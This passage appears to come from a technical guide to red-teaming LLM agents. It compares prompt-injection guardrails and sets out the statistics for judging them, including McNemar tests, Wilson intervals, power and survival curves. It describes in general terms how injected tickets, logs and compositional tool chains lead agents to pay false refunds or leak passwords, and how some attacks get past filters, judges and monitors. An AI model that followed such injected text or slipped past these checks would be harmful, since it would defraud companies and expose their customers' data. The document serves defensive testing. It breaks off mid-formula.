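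Each case counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the filters stopped four of the seven attacks that succeeded without them. Task completion differed by 20 tasks out of 40, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

For the incident-response agent, deleting suspicious text may also mean deleting evidence. An intruder could even add injection-like wording to a log record to try to make the filter remove the record. The filter should therefore keep the original where analysts can see it and alert the SOC. The alert could also shorten detection delay, since it may fire before the agent takes any action.

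### Checks on proposed tool calls

A check of this kind sits between the agent's request and its execution. The simplest version uses fixed rules about the details of a call. A more flexible one asks a second language model whether the call fits what the user wanted. Shaw compared both on GPT-5.6 Terra, along with a third guardrail that works out what the user wants and offers the agent only the tools for that job:

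| Guardrail | Successful attacks, of 43 | Legitimate tasks failed, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 (7.7%) |
| Rules about details | 1 | 3 (5.8%) |
| Only the tools the request needs | 0 | 3 (5.8%) |
| Language-model judge | 1 | 6 (11.5%) |

The judge raised the false rejection rate from 7.7% to 11.5% and stopped no additional attacks. Four tasks failed with no guardrail, so the judge probably caused about two of the six failures. One successful attack is too few to rank the guardrails, but the judge's 367 recorded decisions give a better idea of its quality. The judge refused 6% of legitimate calls and approved the only malicious one. The calls it flagged most confidently were almost never attacks.

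Shaw concludes that a company should set the judge's threshold according to how many false alarms it can tolerate, instead of accepting the default. That is sensible, but changing the threshold won't help much if the judge's scores barely separate attacks from legitimate calls.

MELON also didn't help against the 40 rewritten attacks that Chang and colleagues tested. Eight succeeded with MELON and seven without it. The attacks depended on a condition, often one that the user's request would meet, so they may have done nothing when MELON reran the agent without that request.

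Even a failed attack can produce useful information when a check refuses a call. If the support agent tries to refund an order that doesn't qualify, the refusal identifies the order, the session and probably the ticket. A SOC that receives the refusal as an alert can investigate before any money leaves. If the check only returns an error to the agent, the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

### Limited permissions and data-flow control

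A company can make some tool calls impossible instead of judging whether each one looks malicious. The support agent might have no tool for changing email addresses, or the payment system might reject any refund over £50. These limits hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. They also reduce the damage before containment and leave the SOC fewer attack routes to close.

Fixed limits are too coarse for an agent that does many kinds of work, so some guardrails set permissions for each task. Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of allowed actions, which ordinary software then enforces. DRIFT plans the tool calls in advance and has a language model check whether each step follows the plan. Generated attacks succeeded against DRIFT 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the fixed attack, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the checking model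 is the weak point.

Data-flow control follows information from its source to the calls that use it. CaMeL, the best-known example, works in three steps:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. It never reads the ticket or web page that might contain an attack.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. It can't call any tools.
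3. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks where every value came from and whether a policy allows that source to supply it.

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to refund an order to the card on file, but an attacker has planted a different account number in the ticket. The program takes the card from the order record, so the planted number never reaches the refund tool. If the program did pass a number from the ticket to the tool, the policy could block the call.

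This design stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini in the AutoDojo comparison, but task completion fell from 66.7% to 26.3%. Chang and colleagues found a similar trade-off on GPT-5.6 Luna. With CaMeL, their rewritten attacks succeeded in 1 of 40 cases (2.5%), and the agent completed 27.5% of the users' tasks. A model that must write its program before reading anything will do poorly on a request like "work through the new tickets", because the steps depend on what is in the tickets.

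CaMeL also needs policies for each setting. Ma and colleagues did not test it on their second benchmark, AgentDyn, because writing the policies would have taken too much work. They cite an earlier evaluation on AgentDyn in which CaMeL's attack success and task completion rates were both zero on every model, so the result doesn't show that CaMeL can block attacks while letting an agent do its work.

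Guardrails can also reduce task completion much more on some sets of tasks than on others. Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion by only 3.5 points on AgentDojo, but from 46.7% to 6.7% on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. ROPE, which checks the source only of sensitive details such as a payee, lowered completion on AgentDyn from 46.7% to 43.3%. Generated attacks succeeded in 2.9% of cases with ROPE, compared with 59.1% with no guardrail. On these figures ROPE is the most promising of the ten, although its own developers ran the comparison.

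Tracking data more finely can reduce how often a guardrail blocks legitimate work. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes CompGuard, which follows confidential data between a coding agent's tools. A settings file often contains both a password and a harmless port number. When CompGuard treated the whole file as confidential, it stopped 10% of legitimate developer tasks. Tracking each setting separately reduced this to 2%.

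Data-flow control has weaknesses that better software won't remove. It depends on labels marking which sources to trust, so an attack from an insider or a mislabelled source may get through. Chang and colleagues also point out that text an agent saves to memory can return later as trusted guidance. Writing to memory therefore needs separate controls.

The main weakness for the support agent is that these systems treat the user as trusted and the data as untrusted, even when the user is a fraudulent customer. If a customer lies about having bought insurance, the request comes from the source that CaMeL trusts. To stop this, the company needs to check the claim against its own records before the payment system accepts the refund.

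### Human approval

A company can require a person to approve certain tool calls before they execute. LivePI, the benchmark that uses working email and chat accounts, tested this as part of a two-layer guardrail. The first layer searches incoming text for known injection patterns and only reports matches to the second. The second applies fixed rules to those matches, the details of each proposed tool call and the session history, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

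With this guardrail, the success rate of the 169 attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to 0%. Zhao and colleagues also ran 123 ordinary tasks, in which the agent made 899 tool calls. The rules sent eight calls for review and blocked one, interrupting 1% of calls. If each interruption occurred in a different task, the rules affected about 7% of tasks.

These figures are encouraging, but they make the guardrail look better than it is, as the researchers largely acknowledge. They wrote seven of the rules specifically for the resources that the benchmark attacks, such as the test wallet. Those rules did not cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks, which helps explain why so few calls needed review. The 0% figure also depends on a person refusing every attack that the guardrail held for review.

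Human reviewers may not catch the attacks that reach them. A reviewer who sees only "refund £40 to customer" may approve it because it looks like dozens of other requests. Chang and colleagues note that people can't catch planted text if the review screen hides it or shows it in encoded form. At LivePI's review rate, an agent making 10,000 calls a day would send 89 of them to a person. At two minutes each, that is about three hours of repetitive work in which nearly every request is legitimate. A red team should therefore mix attacks into a realistic stream of reviews and count how many the staff approve.

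Requiring human approval makes sense for rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as changing the email address on an account. It is a poor fit for alert triage, because the agent would save the SOC little work if a person had to approve every closed alert. Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts would take less work, but it would detect wrong closures only after they happened.

### Added latency

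The delay a guardrail adds ranges from microseconds to minutes. CompGuard adds about 61 microseconds to each call, which no user would notice. AgentRedGuard adds 39 milliseconds per tool response, or less than a second over a task with 20 responses. AgentWatcher, the injection detector described earlier, takes ten seconds per check, so 20 checks would take more than three minutes. A human reviewer may take far longer, especially at night.

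A guardrail that delays the isolation of a compromised server gives the intruder more time. A SOC should therefore measure how long the guardrail delays the incident-response agent's legitimate containment actions, as well as how many harmful ones it stops. To limit the delay, the SOC could let the agent isolate ordinary laptops automatically and require approval only for critical servers.

### Monitoring with automatic shutdown

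Monitoring with automatic shutdown, such as the circuit breakers described earlier, is the only guardrail here meant mainly to shorten detection delay and time to containment. It will rarely lower the exploit success rate, because the agent has usually taken at least one harmful action before the alarm goes off.

The before-and-after evidence is thinnest for this kind of guardrail. Xiao and colleagues timed their self-repairing agents but did not compare a SOC's times with and without the system. A red team would have to run that comparison itself, with the same attacks, staff and alerting rules in both configurations.

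A company might suspend the support agent after three refused refunds in ten minutes. A lower limit would contain attacks sooner but would also let anyone who files a few suspicious tickets halt customer support. Suspending only the affected session would reduce that risk, provided the attacker can't open another.

### Blocking and preventing

A guardrail can block an attack too late to prevent the harm. Suppose the support agent starts sending an attacker 500 customer records in batches of 100, and a monitor cuts the connection after the second batch. The system will log the attack as blocked even though the attacker already has 200 records.

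Shah and Kathrotia studied attacks in which each step looks harmless by itself. For example, one tool checks a settings file that contains passwords and writes a report to a shared folder, and another sends reports to an outside address. Neither tool breaks a rule, but an agent that runs one after the other can leak the passwords. Without a guardrail, three Gemini models completed 72.9% to 84.5% of these attacks, and the attacker often needed only a routine-sounding work request.

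CompGuard gives the agent permission to use one tool at a time, tracks where secrets go, and kills the tool's process after each step. Shah and Kathrotia report that it blocked 100% of the attacks, but also give a net success rate of 0.0% to 0.8% before this shutdown. The second figure apparently counts attacks that had already achieved something, such as leaking data, when the block took effect, which would mean CompGuard didn't prevent every attack. Even 0.8% is a very good result, equal to a single run if the 354 completed trials were split evenly among the three models.

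Even when a guardrail blocks an attack before any data leaves, changes the agent has already made can remain. If CompGuard stopped only the outgoing message, the passwords would still be in the shared folder, where another tool could pick them up. A check that refuses a false refund doesn't undo an email change the agent made a minute earlier.

A red team should therefore look for the harm itself, for example by checking the attacker's intended destination for the data, rather than rely on the guardrail's log. If the guardrail prevented every unauthorised action, there is no detection delay to measure, but the team should still record whether the SOC learned of the attempt. If some data escaped before the block, detection delay starts when the first data left.

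### Which actions a guardrail can see

A guardrail can stop only the actions that pass through it. A check on tool calls may detect an agent's request to run a script, but the script can then open files and network connections without another tool call. Shah and Kathrotia therefore enforce CompGuard's limits in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles those operations however the script requests them. Five scanners that examined each tool separately before use detected none of the tools in Shah and Kathrotia's attacks, which is unsurprising because each was harmless by itself.

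Mislabelled text can create a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues traced the success of their group-chat attacks partly to the agent's software, which labelled messages from anyone in the group as user messages, and emails and web pages as tool results. A guardrail that marked or filtered only tool results would have missed the group-chat messages.

One way to find such gaps is to list the harmful actions an agent could take and mark which controls each would pass through. For a hypothetical support agent, part of the list might look like this:

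| Harmful action | Passes through the tool-call check? | Passes through the payment system's refund limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a false refund | Yes | Yes |
| The agent changes an account's email address | Yes | No |
| A script started by the agent pays a refund | No | Yes |
| The agent puts the attacker's link in a reply | No | No |

A control may still allow an action that passes through it. For example, a refund below the limit would go through, and the tool-call check might approve it. But a "No" means the action doesn't pass through the control, so improving the control can't help. The company could spend months tuning its tool-call check without reducing the chance that the malicious link reaches a customer.

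Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine public benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the text is hidden or whether it aims to alter the agent's memory. Of the 144 possible pairings of categories from different properties, 19 appeared in none of the benchmarks. A company that tests only with public attacks could therefore miss a weakness in its own agent. It should write at least one scenario for every row of its list, including rows where it expects the guardrail to fail, because it can still measure how quickly the SOC notices and contains those attacks.

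## Testing whether the exploit success rate fell

In the invented campaign described earlier, a red team ran the same 120 attack scenarios with and without a guardrail. Suppose the attacks succeeded in 42 scenarios without the guardrail (35%) and in 18 with it (15%). An agent can behave differently on two runs of the same scenario, so the team has to work out how easily chance alone could have produced this drop.

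Each scenario ran under both configurations, so the team can sort the scenarios by what happened in each:

| | Succeeded with the guardrail | Failed with the guardrail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without the guardrail | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Failed without the guardrail | 4 | 74 | 78 |
| Total | 18 | 102 | 120 |

### McNemar's exact test

The 14 attacks that always worked and the 74 that never did can't show which configuration is safer. The evidence comes from the 32 scenarios in which the result changed. If the guardrail made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test asks how often 32 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 4. There are 41,449 ways to get four heads or fewer, out of 2³² possible sequences, and doubling the result covers equally uneven splits in the other direction:

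p = 2 × 41,449 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00002

Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, and this p-value is far below that. It is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the guardrail does nothing, not the probability that the guardrail is useless. *ASPI* (2026) uses the same test to compare injections in a tool's output with injections in the reply to an agent's clarifying question.

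Results can change between identical runs, so the four scenarios in which the attack worked only with the guardrail may not mean that the guardrail backfired. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran two Gemini models on 400 attacks from a public benchmark, then repeated the runs with nothing changed. The result differed in 13.8% of cases for one model and 8.1% for the other. At a rate of 10%, a team that ran 120 scenarios twice without any guardrail would see about 12 changes, perhaps six in each direction.

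The p-value doesn't say how much the guardrail helped. For that, the team needs the difference between the two rates and its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance:

difference = (28 − 4) ÷ 120 = 20 percentage points

standard error = √(28 + 4 − (28 − 4)² ÷ 120) ÷ 120 ≈ 4.35 percentage points

Extending 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimated reduction gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5 to 28.5 percentage points. Intervals made this way should contain the true value 95% of the time. The company should consider the whole range before it pays for the guardrail, since a reduction of 11.5 points may not be worth the same price as one of 28.5.

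McNemar's test detects a difference from any cause, so a significant result is evidence about the guardrail only if nothing else changed between the runs. Bounite and Iklassov ran Llama 3.1 8B on the same 400 attacks with the agent's tools listed in alphabetical order and then in reverse. Of these attacks, 84 worked only with the alphabetical list and 9 only with the reversed one. The difference of 18.8 points is highly significant, but no guardrail was involved. The attackers' tools all had names beginning with capital letters, which the software sorted ahead of the others, and some models are more likely to choose the tool listed first. If installing a guardrail happened to reorder the tool list, the team could wrongly credit or blame the guardrail for the resulting change in exploit success.

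Crashed runs can also bias the comparison. In the same study, one guardrail put markers around the user's task, and the server for Mistral-Nemo rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 cases as a result. The benchmark counted every rejection as a failed attack, so the attack success rate looked almost unchanged, at 30.0% with the guardrail and 30.5% without it. On the 320 cases that ran properly every time, the guardrail raised the success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. A team should rerun crashed scenarios or, if that isn't possible, drop them from both configurations and report how many it dropped.

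### When to use Fisher's exact test

McNemar's test requires each scenario's outcome under both configurations. If the two configurations faced different scenarios, or a study published only its totals, the usual choice is Fisher's exact test. For the invented campaign, it gives a p-value of about 0.0005, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 42 and 18 if the 60 successes were distributed at random among the 240 runs, with 120 runs in each group.

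The p-value from Fisher's test is still convincing, but it is more than 20 times the one from McNemar's test on the same runs. The interval for the difference also widens, to between 9.3 and 30.7 points. Fisher's test does not account for some scenarios being easy for an attacker and others nearly impossible under either configuration. Comparing each scenario with itself across configurations removes that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision "free" because it takes no extra runs.

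Fisher's test can also make evidence look too strong if the runs within a group are related. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) compared its guardrail with a simpler allow-list by counting how often an injected message got through. Fisher's test over all the runs gave p = 0.03, but many of the runs came from matched pairs of cases, and counting each pair once raised p to 0.06. Every pair that differed favoured the new guardrail, but a p-value of 0.06 implies there were only five such pairs, since five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. This test needs at least six differing pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level, and with exactly six, all of them must agree.

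### Small counts and zeros

The usual 95% confidence interval for a single success rate is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. If no attack succeeded, p is zero and the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true success rate is certain to be zero.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every possible true rate whose expected count is close enough to the observed count, given the spread that rate would produce. With no successes in n attempts, the upper limit of the 95% interval is 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84).

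| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 42 of 120 (campaign, no guardrail) | 35% | 27.1% to 43.9% |
| 18 of 120 (campaign, guardrail) | 15% | 9.7% to 22.5% |
| 1 of 43 | 2.3% | 0.4% to 12.1% |
| 0 of 43 | 0% | 0% to 8.2% |
| 0 of 120 | 0% | 0% to 3.1% |

The results from 43 attacks come from Shaw. A guardrail that stopped all 43 could still let through about one in 12 similar attacks. The last row applies to the direct overrides that Pandey and Bhujang tried on an undefended classifier.

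Researchers disagree about how far to trust the simpler formula. Miller recommends it and considers resampling unnecessary in most cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated results whose true rate was known. With 100 test items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Ordinary resampling also did badly. Wilson intervals performed well, as did a Bayesian method that treats every true rate as equally plausible before updating on the results. For 0 of 43, the Bayesian upper limit is about 8.0%, close enough to the Wilson limit that the choice between them hardly matters.

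The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Miller is writing about tests of around 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple formula works with thousands. Red teams usually have far fewer scenarios, so they should follow the advice of Bowyer and colleagues.

The campaign's interval for the paired difference used the simple formula, which Bowyer and colleagues found also fails for paired comparisons when samples are small. One common correction adds 1 to each of the two counts of changed scenarios and 2 to the total. Here that gives 11.0 to 28.4 points instead of 11.5 to 28.5, so the simple formula causes little error at this sample size, though the error might be large with 20 scenarios.

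### How many scenarios to run

A test can easily miss a guardrail that works. Its power is the chance that it will find a real effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two separate groups of scenarios, with true success rates p₁ and p₂, an approximate formula is:

scenarios per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05. To detect a fall from 60% to 35%, the formula gives 59 scenarios per group, while Shaw's slightly different calculation gives 62. To detect a fall from 5% to 2%, the formula gives about 590 per group.

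Many current models resist fixed attacks so well that the second case is the realistic one. Shaw therefore calls the guardrail comparison on GPT-5.6 Terra underpowered, rather than claiming that the guardrails had no effect.

Running the same scenarios with and without the guardrail reduces the number of runs needed. If the guardrail cut the success rate from 5% to 2% and never caused an attack to succeed, about 260 scenarios, each run once per configuration, would be enough to detect the drop. That is 520 runs, compared with nearly 1,200 if each configuration were tested on different scenarios. More would be needed if, by chance, some attacks failed without the guardrail and succeeded with it.

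A team with a fixed budget will often learn more by improving its attacks until they succeed regularly without the guardrail than by writing hundreds of new scenarios that almost never work. A fall in the success rate from 50% to 20% removes three-fifths of the successes, as does a fall from 5% to 2%, but the larger drop takes only about 36 scenarios per group to detect.

### Repeated runs

A team might instead run each of the 120 scenarios five times, for 600 runs per configuration, because a single run is a noisy measurement. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that an agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of each task counted toward it. The scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choices. Miller advises against lowering the temperature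 just to reduce noise, since it changes how the model behaves.

But 600 runs of 120 scenarios don't carry as much information as runs of 600 different scenarios. If an attack works four times on one ticket, a fifth success is no great surprise. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike repeated runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (always the same). With m runs per scenario, survey statisticians divide the total number of runs by the *design effect*:

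design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.6, five runs per scenario give a design effect of 3.4, so the 600 runs provide about as much information as 176 independent runs. Even with unlimited repeats, the 120 scenarios could not provide more information than 200 independent runs. A ρ of 0.6 is plausible for agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured correlations between 0.304 and 0.774 for different models on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Those figures describe success at ordinary work, so a red team should estimate its own ρ from a pilot.

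Running McNemar's test on all 600 pairs of runs would treat the pairs as independent and make the p-value far too small. Several other methods would work better.

The simplest way to handle repeated runs is to average them within each scenario first. If an attack works in four of five runs without the guardrail and one of five with it, that scenario's difference is 60 percentage points. The team then has 120 differences, one per scenario, and can calculate their mean and standard error. Averaging can greatly increase power when it removes run-to-run noise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, increasing the number of runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Bounite and Iklassov created an artificial guardrail that lowered the success rate by 3 points. McNemar's test on one run per configuration detected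 the drop in only 29.5% of trials, while a test on the average of six runs detected it every time.

*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents' memory, includes a cruder version of the same idea. It takes the majority result from three runs of each case and applies McNemar's test to those results. This is easy to explain, but it treats an attack that worked twice the same as one that worked three times.

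Clustered standard errors keep the individual runs in the analysis and widen the confidence interval according to how closely runs of the same scenario agree. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

A third option is to resample whole scenarios. The team draws 120 scenarios at random from its own 120, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each scenario's runs under both configurations. It calculates the difference in exploit success rate between the configurations, then repeats this process several thousand times. The middle 95% of those differences is the interval.

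Mixed-effects logistic regression takes more work but can answer more questions. It models the odds of success in each run, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log odds of success = a + b × (1 with the guardrail, 0 without) + u

Here b is the guardrail's effect, and u adjusts for how easy each scenario is to attack. The team can add a term for the type of agent to estimate whether the guardrail helps the support agent more than the incident-response agent. The model can also handle scenarios with different numbers of runs. But the software may fail to produce a stable estimate if nearly every attack fails, and readers tend to mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of success rates.

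All four methods still treat the scenarios as independent, and they may not be. For example, a team might create 120 scenarios by writing ten versions of each of 12 attacks. If the correlation ρ between versions of the same attack is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 120 scenarios provide about as much information as 22 independent ones.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect with mathematics questions generated from templates. When a test used 100 questions from 100 templates, the model's score typically varied by 2.65 points between draws of questions. With ten questions from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.24 points. The effect was much weaker for programming tasks grouped by the project they came from, where ρ was typically about 0.03. Attack scenarios could fall anywhere in this range, though ten rewordings of one false refund claim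 are probably closer to the mathematics templates.

The obvious remedy, clustering or resampling by idea, is unreliable when there are few ideas. With ten templates, Qiu's nominal 95% intervals from resampling contained the true score only 85% of the time. With tasks from a single project, they never did, because there was nothing to resample. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar problem with clustered standard errors in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that allowed for the groups gave reliable intervals. It is better to start with a larger number of distinct attacks.

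### Testing several guardrails

A company that tests four useless guardrails, each at the 0.05 level, has about an 18.5% chance of finding at least one "significant" improvement if the tests are independent. Holm's method keeps that chance at or below 5%. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with an increasingly lenient threshold and stops at the first that fails. In a hypothetical comparison of four guardrails:

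| Guardrail | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| B | 0.02 | 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167 | No |
| C | 0.03 | 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025 | No |
| D | 0.20 | 0.05 | No |

Three of the four would have passed without the correction. Guardrails B and C may well work, but these results aren't enough to show it. The company could test them again with more scenarios.

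Correcting for multiple comparisons sacrifices little statistical power when effects are large. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, applied Holm's method to 108 comparisons, and none of the conclusions changed. The guardrails in that study had either almost no effect or an effect of at least 97.5 points.

A team can also make more comparisons than it realizes. Testing the two agents separately makes two comparisons, and splitting each by the attacker's goal makes several more. Before the first run, the team should write down which comparisons it will treat as tests. It should present anything else it notices as a hypothesis to test in the next campaign.

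### Checking that the agent still does its job

Exploit success can fall significantly because the agent has stopped working. Bounite and Iklassov tested a written warning that lowered Mistral-Nemo's attack success rate by about 25 points. In 76 of the 110 cases where an attack worked without the warning but failed with it, the agent made no tool calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same warning cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 50.5% to 17.0%.

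The team therefore also needs to test task completion. The usual significance test isn't enough, because failing to find a significant drop doesn't show that there was none, and a smaller test is more likely to miss a real drop. A *non-inferiority test* instead requires evidence that any loss in completion is acceptably small. The company first chooses the largest loss it would accept, called the margin. The guardrail passes only if the confidence interval for the change in completion excludes losses of that size or larger.

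Suppose the company in the invented campaign will accept a drop in completion rate of less than 5 percentage points, and its team runs 200 legitimate tasks under both configurations. The agent completes 184 without the guardrail and 180 with it. Ten tasks succeed only without the guardrail and six only with it. McNemar's test gives p = 0.45, which does not show that the guardrail had no effect on legitimate work. The 95% interval for the change in completion rate runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 1.9. A loss of more than 5 points therefore remains possible, and the guardrail does not meet the company's requirement.

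If the team ran 400 tasks and got the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8, and the guardrail would pass. The observed loss is 2 points in both cases, but the larger test narrows the range of plausible losses.

The company should base the margin on the consequences of failed tasks. For a support agent that handles 10,000 tickets a day, a 5-percentage-point drop in task success would send up to 500 more tickets a day to staff. As with severity weights, the company should choose the margin before the first run. It doesn't need Holm's method to adjust for testing both task success and exploit success, because it will install the guardrail only if both tests succeed.

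### A published result re-examined

These methods can also test published claims. In Chang and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.6 Luna, rewritten attacks succeeded in 7 of 40 cases with no guardrail and in 1 of 40 with CaMeL, an apparent reduction of six-sevenths.

The paper gives these results as percentages, but the counts can be recovered exactly because it states the number of cases, and 17.5% and 2.5% of 40 are 7 and 1. Counts rebuilt from rounded percentages can be wrong, and Shaw criticises the use of such counts to calculate significance for the benchmark in the *Silent Failures* audit.

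Fisher's test on 7 of 40 and 1 of 40 gives p ≈ 0.057, just short of significance. Every configuration faced the same 40 cases, so McNemar's test would be the better choice, but the paper doesn't report the results case by case. There are two possibilities:

- If CaMeL's one failure was also one of the seven without a guardrail, six cases changed and all favoured CaMeL. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.031.
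- If it was a different case, seven changes favoured CaMeL and one went against it, which gives p ≈ 0.070.

Whether the result is significant therefore depends on one unpublished detail. Chang and colleagues also tested three other guardrails on the same model, so Holm's method would require the smallest of the four p-values to be at or below 0.0125. CaMeL's p-value is above that threshold in both cases. The study offers at most suggestive evidence that CaMeL reduced these attacks, although CaMeL's design and its results elsewhere make a real effect likely.

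The evidence that the study's two filters differ in completed user tasks is much stronger. Of 40 tasks, 36 were completed with PromptArmor and 16 with the small classifier. The paper doesn't report how many tasks were completed with both filters here either, but even the least favourable pairing, with 24 tasks completed only with PromptArmor and 4 only with the classifier, gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

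### Attacks outside the sample

A p-value or confidence interval accounts for chance in which scenarios the team tested and how the agent behaved, but not for an attacker who does something different. None of Chang and colleagues' 40 original cases succeeded against the unguarded agent, which gives a Wilson interval with an upper limit of 8.8%. After they rewrote the cases, 17.5% succeeded. The interval was valid only for attacks like the original 40.

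Larger samples of the same scenarios don't show how well the guardrail stops new attacks. The team in the hypothetical campaign could run 10,000 variations of its 120 scenarios and estimate the guardrail's effect on them to within one percentage point, but an intruder who found a new way to word a log entry might still get past it every time.

The 20-point reduction in the invented campaign therefore applies only to the injected texts the team used. In the round where attackers adapt to the guardrail, they will probably use different texts against each configuration. The team can still pair the results by scenario if the environment, the attacker's goal and the attack budget stay the same. McNemar's test then compares how often an attacker with that budget succeeds with and without the guardrail.

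## Comparing detection and containment times

In the invented campaign, the guardrail reduced successful attacks from 42 to 18. The company will also want to know whether the SOC now detects and contains attacks sooner. That is harder to test, partly because some attacks are never detected or contained and so have no time to record, and partly because the guardrail changes the set of attacks being timed.

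### Attacks with no recorded time

Suppose a team watches ten successful attacks for 60 minutes each. The SOC detects seven, after 2, 3, 5, 8, 8, 13 and 21 minutes, and misses the other three. Statisticians call the three missing times *censored*, because the team knows only that each is longer than 60 minutes.

The mean of the seven known times is 8.6 minutes, but it leaves out the three attacks that went undetected longest. Counting each of those as 60 minutes gives a mean of 24 minutes over all ten. This is the *restricted mean*, the average time an attack went undetected within the first hour. The average detection delay could be far longer, since nobody knows when the SOC would have found those three.

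Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, studied how to measure detection delay in programs that watch a stream of data for a sudden change. In their simulations, where they knew the true delay, averaging only the detected changes underestimated it, and a method that included the missed changes came closer. On 51,326 recordings of people's movements, that average also became erratic for the strictest detectors, which raised too few alarms for a stable result.

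### The Kaplan–Meier curve

They adapted the Kaplan–Meier curve, which medical researchers use to estimate the share of patients still alive at each point after treatment. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1977) explain the idea behind it in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*. To live 31 days, a patient must live 30 days and then one more, so the chance of living 31 days is the chance of living 30 multiplied by the chance that someone alive after 30 days survives the next.

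For attacks, "alive" means undetected. The curve drops only when the SOC detects something:

| Minute | Undetected just before | Detected | Share of these still undetected | Share of all attacks still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 50% |
| 13 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 40% |
| 21 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 30% |

The median delay is 8 minutes, when the curve first reaches 50%. The area under the curve up to 60 minutes is again the restricted mean, 24 minutes.

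The method improves on simple counting when runs end early. Suppose the test environment crashes 10 minutes into one of the three undetected attacks. That run is still among those at risk at minute 8, but not at minute 13, and the curve ends at 25%. Dropping the run entirely would give 22%, and treating it as undetected for the full hour would give 30%.

This works only if the reason a run ended is unrelated to how soon the SOC would have detected the attack. A random crash meets that condition, but stopping a run because the attacker is about to do serious damage doesn't, since the SOC might have been about to notice. Peto and colleagues say there is no satisfactory way to allow for patients who leave a trial because their treatment is failing, and advise researchers to prevent such withdrawals. Miyagawa and Ebihara cite a simulation study in which the curve tolerated up to 90% censoring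 at random, but warn that bias rises sharply if observation tends to stop just before the event.

A monitor can cause this problem itself. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, built a detector that reads a social-media account's posts one at a time and either continues monitoring, flags the account or passes it as genuine. A pass ends the observation, and treating it as censoring would assume that the detector would later have flagged cleared accounts as often as those it was still monitoring. If a SOC's monitor stops checking sessions it has classified as safe, the team should count an attack in a cleared session as undetected for the full hour.

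The right-hand end of the curve also needs care because it can rest on very few attacks. In the example, it stays flat at 30% from minute 21, but only three attacks are left to observe, so this doesn't mean that the SOC would never find the remaining attacks. Peto and colleagues recommend printing the number still at risk along the bottom of the graph.

*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies the method to a slower security process, estimating how long known vulnerabilities stay unfixed in long-term versions of the Linux kernel. Its starting dates are approximate because the researchers had to infer when each flaw entered the code. A red team, by contrast, can record when its own attack took effect.

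### The log-rank test

Suppose the team tests a second configuration on ten more attacks. The SOC detects nine, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 15 minutes, and misses one. The team can use the log-rank test to check whether chance could explain the difference between the two curves.

If the configurations were equally good, detections at any moment should divide between them in proportion to the attacks still undetected. At minute 8, seven attacks remain undetected in the first group and four in the second, and the SOC detects three. The first group's expected share is 3 × 7/11, or 1.9, and its actual share is two. Adding up every detection time gives these totals:

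| | Detected | Expected if there were no difference |
|---|---|---|
| First configuration | 7 | 9.7 |
| Second configuration | 9 | 6.3 |

The test statistic is the sum of (detected − expected)² ÷ expected:

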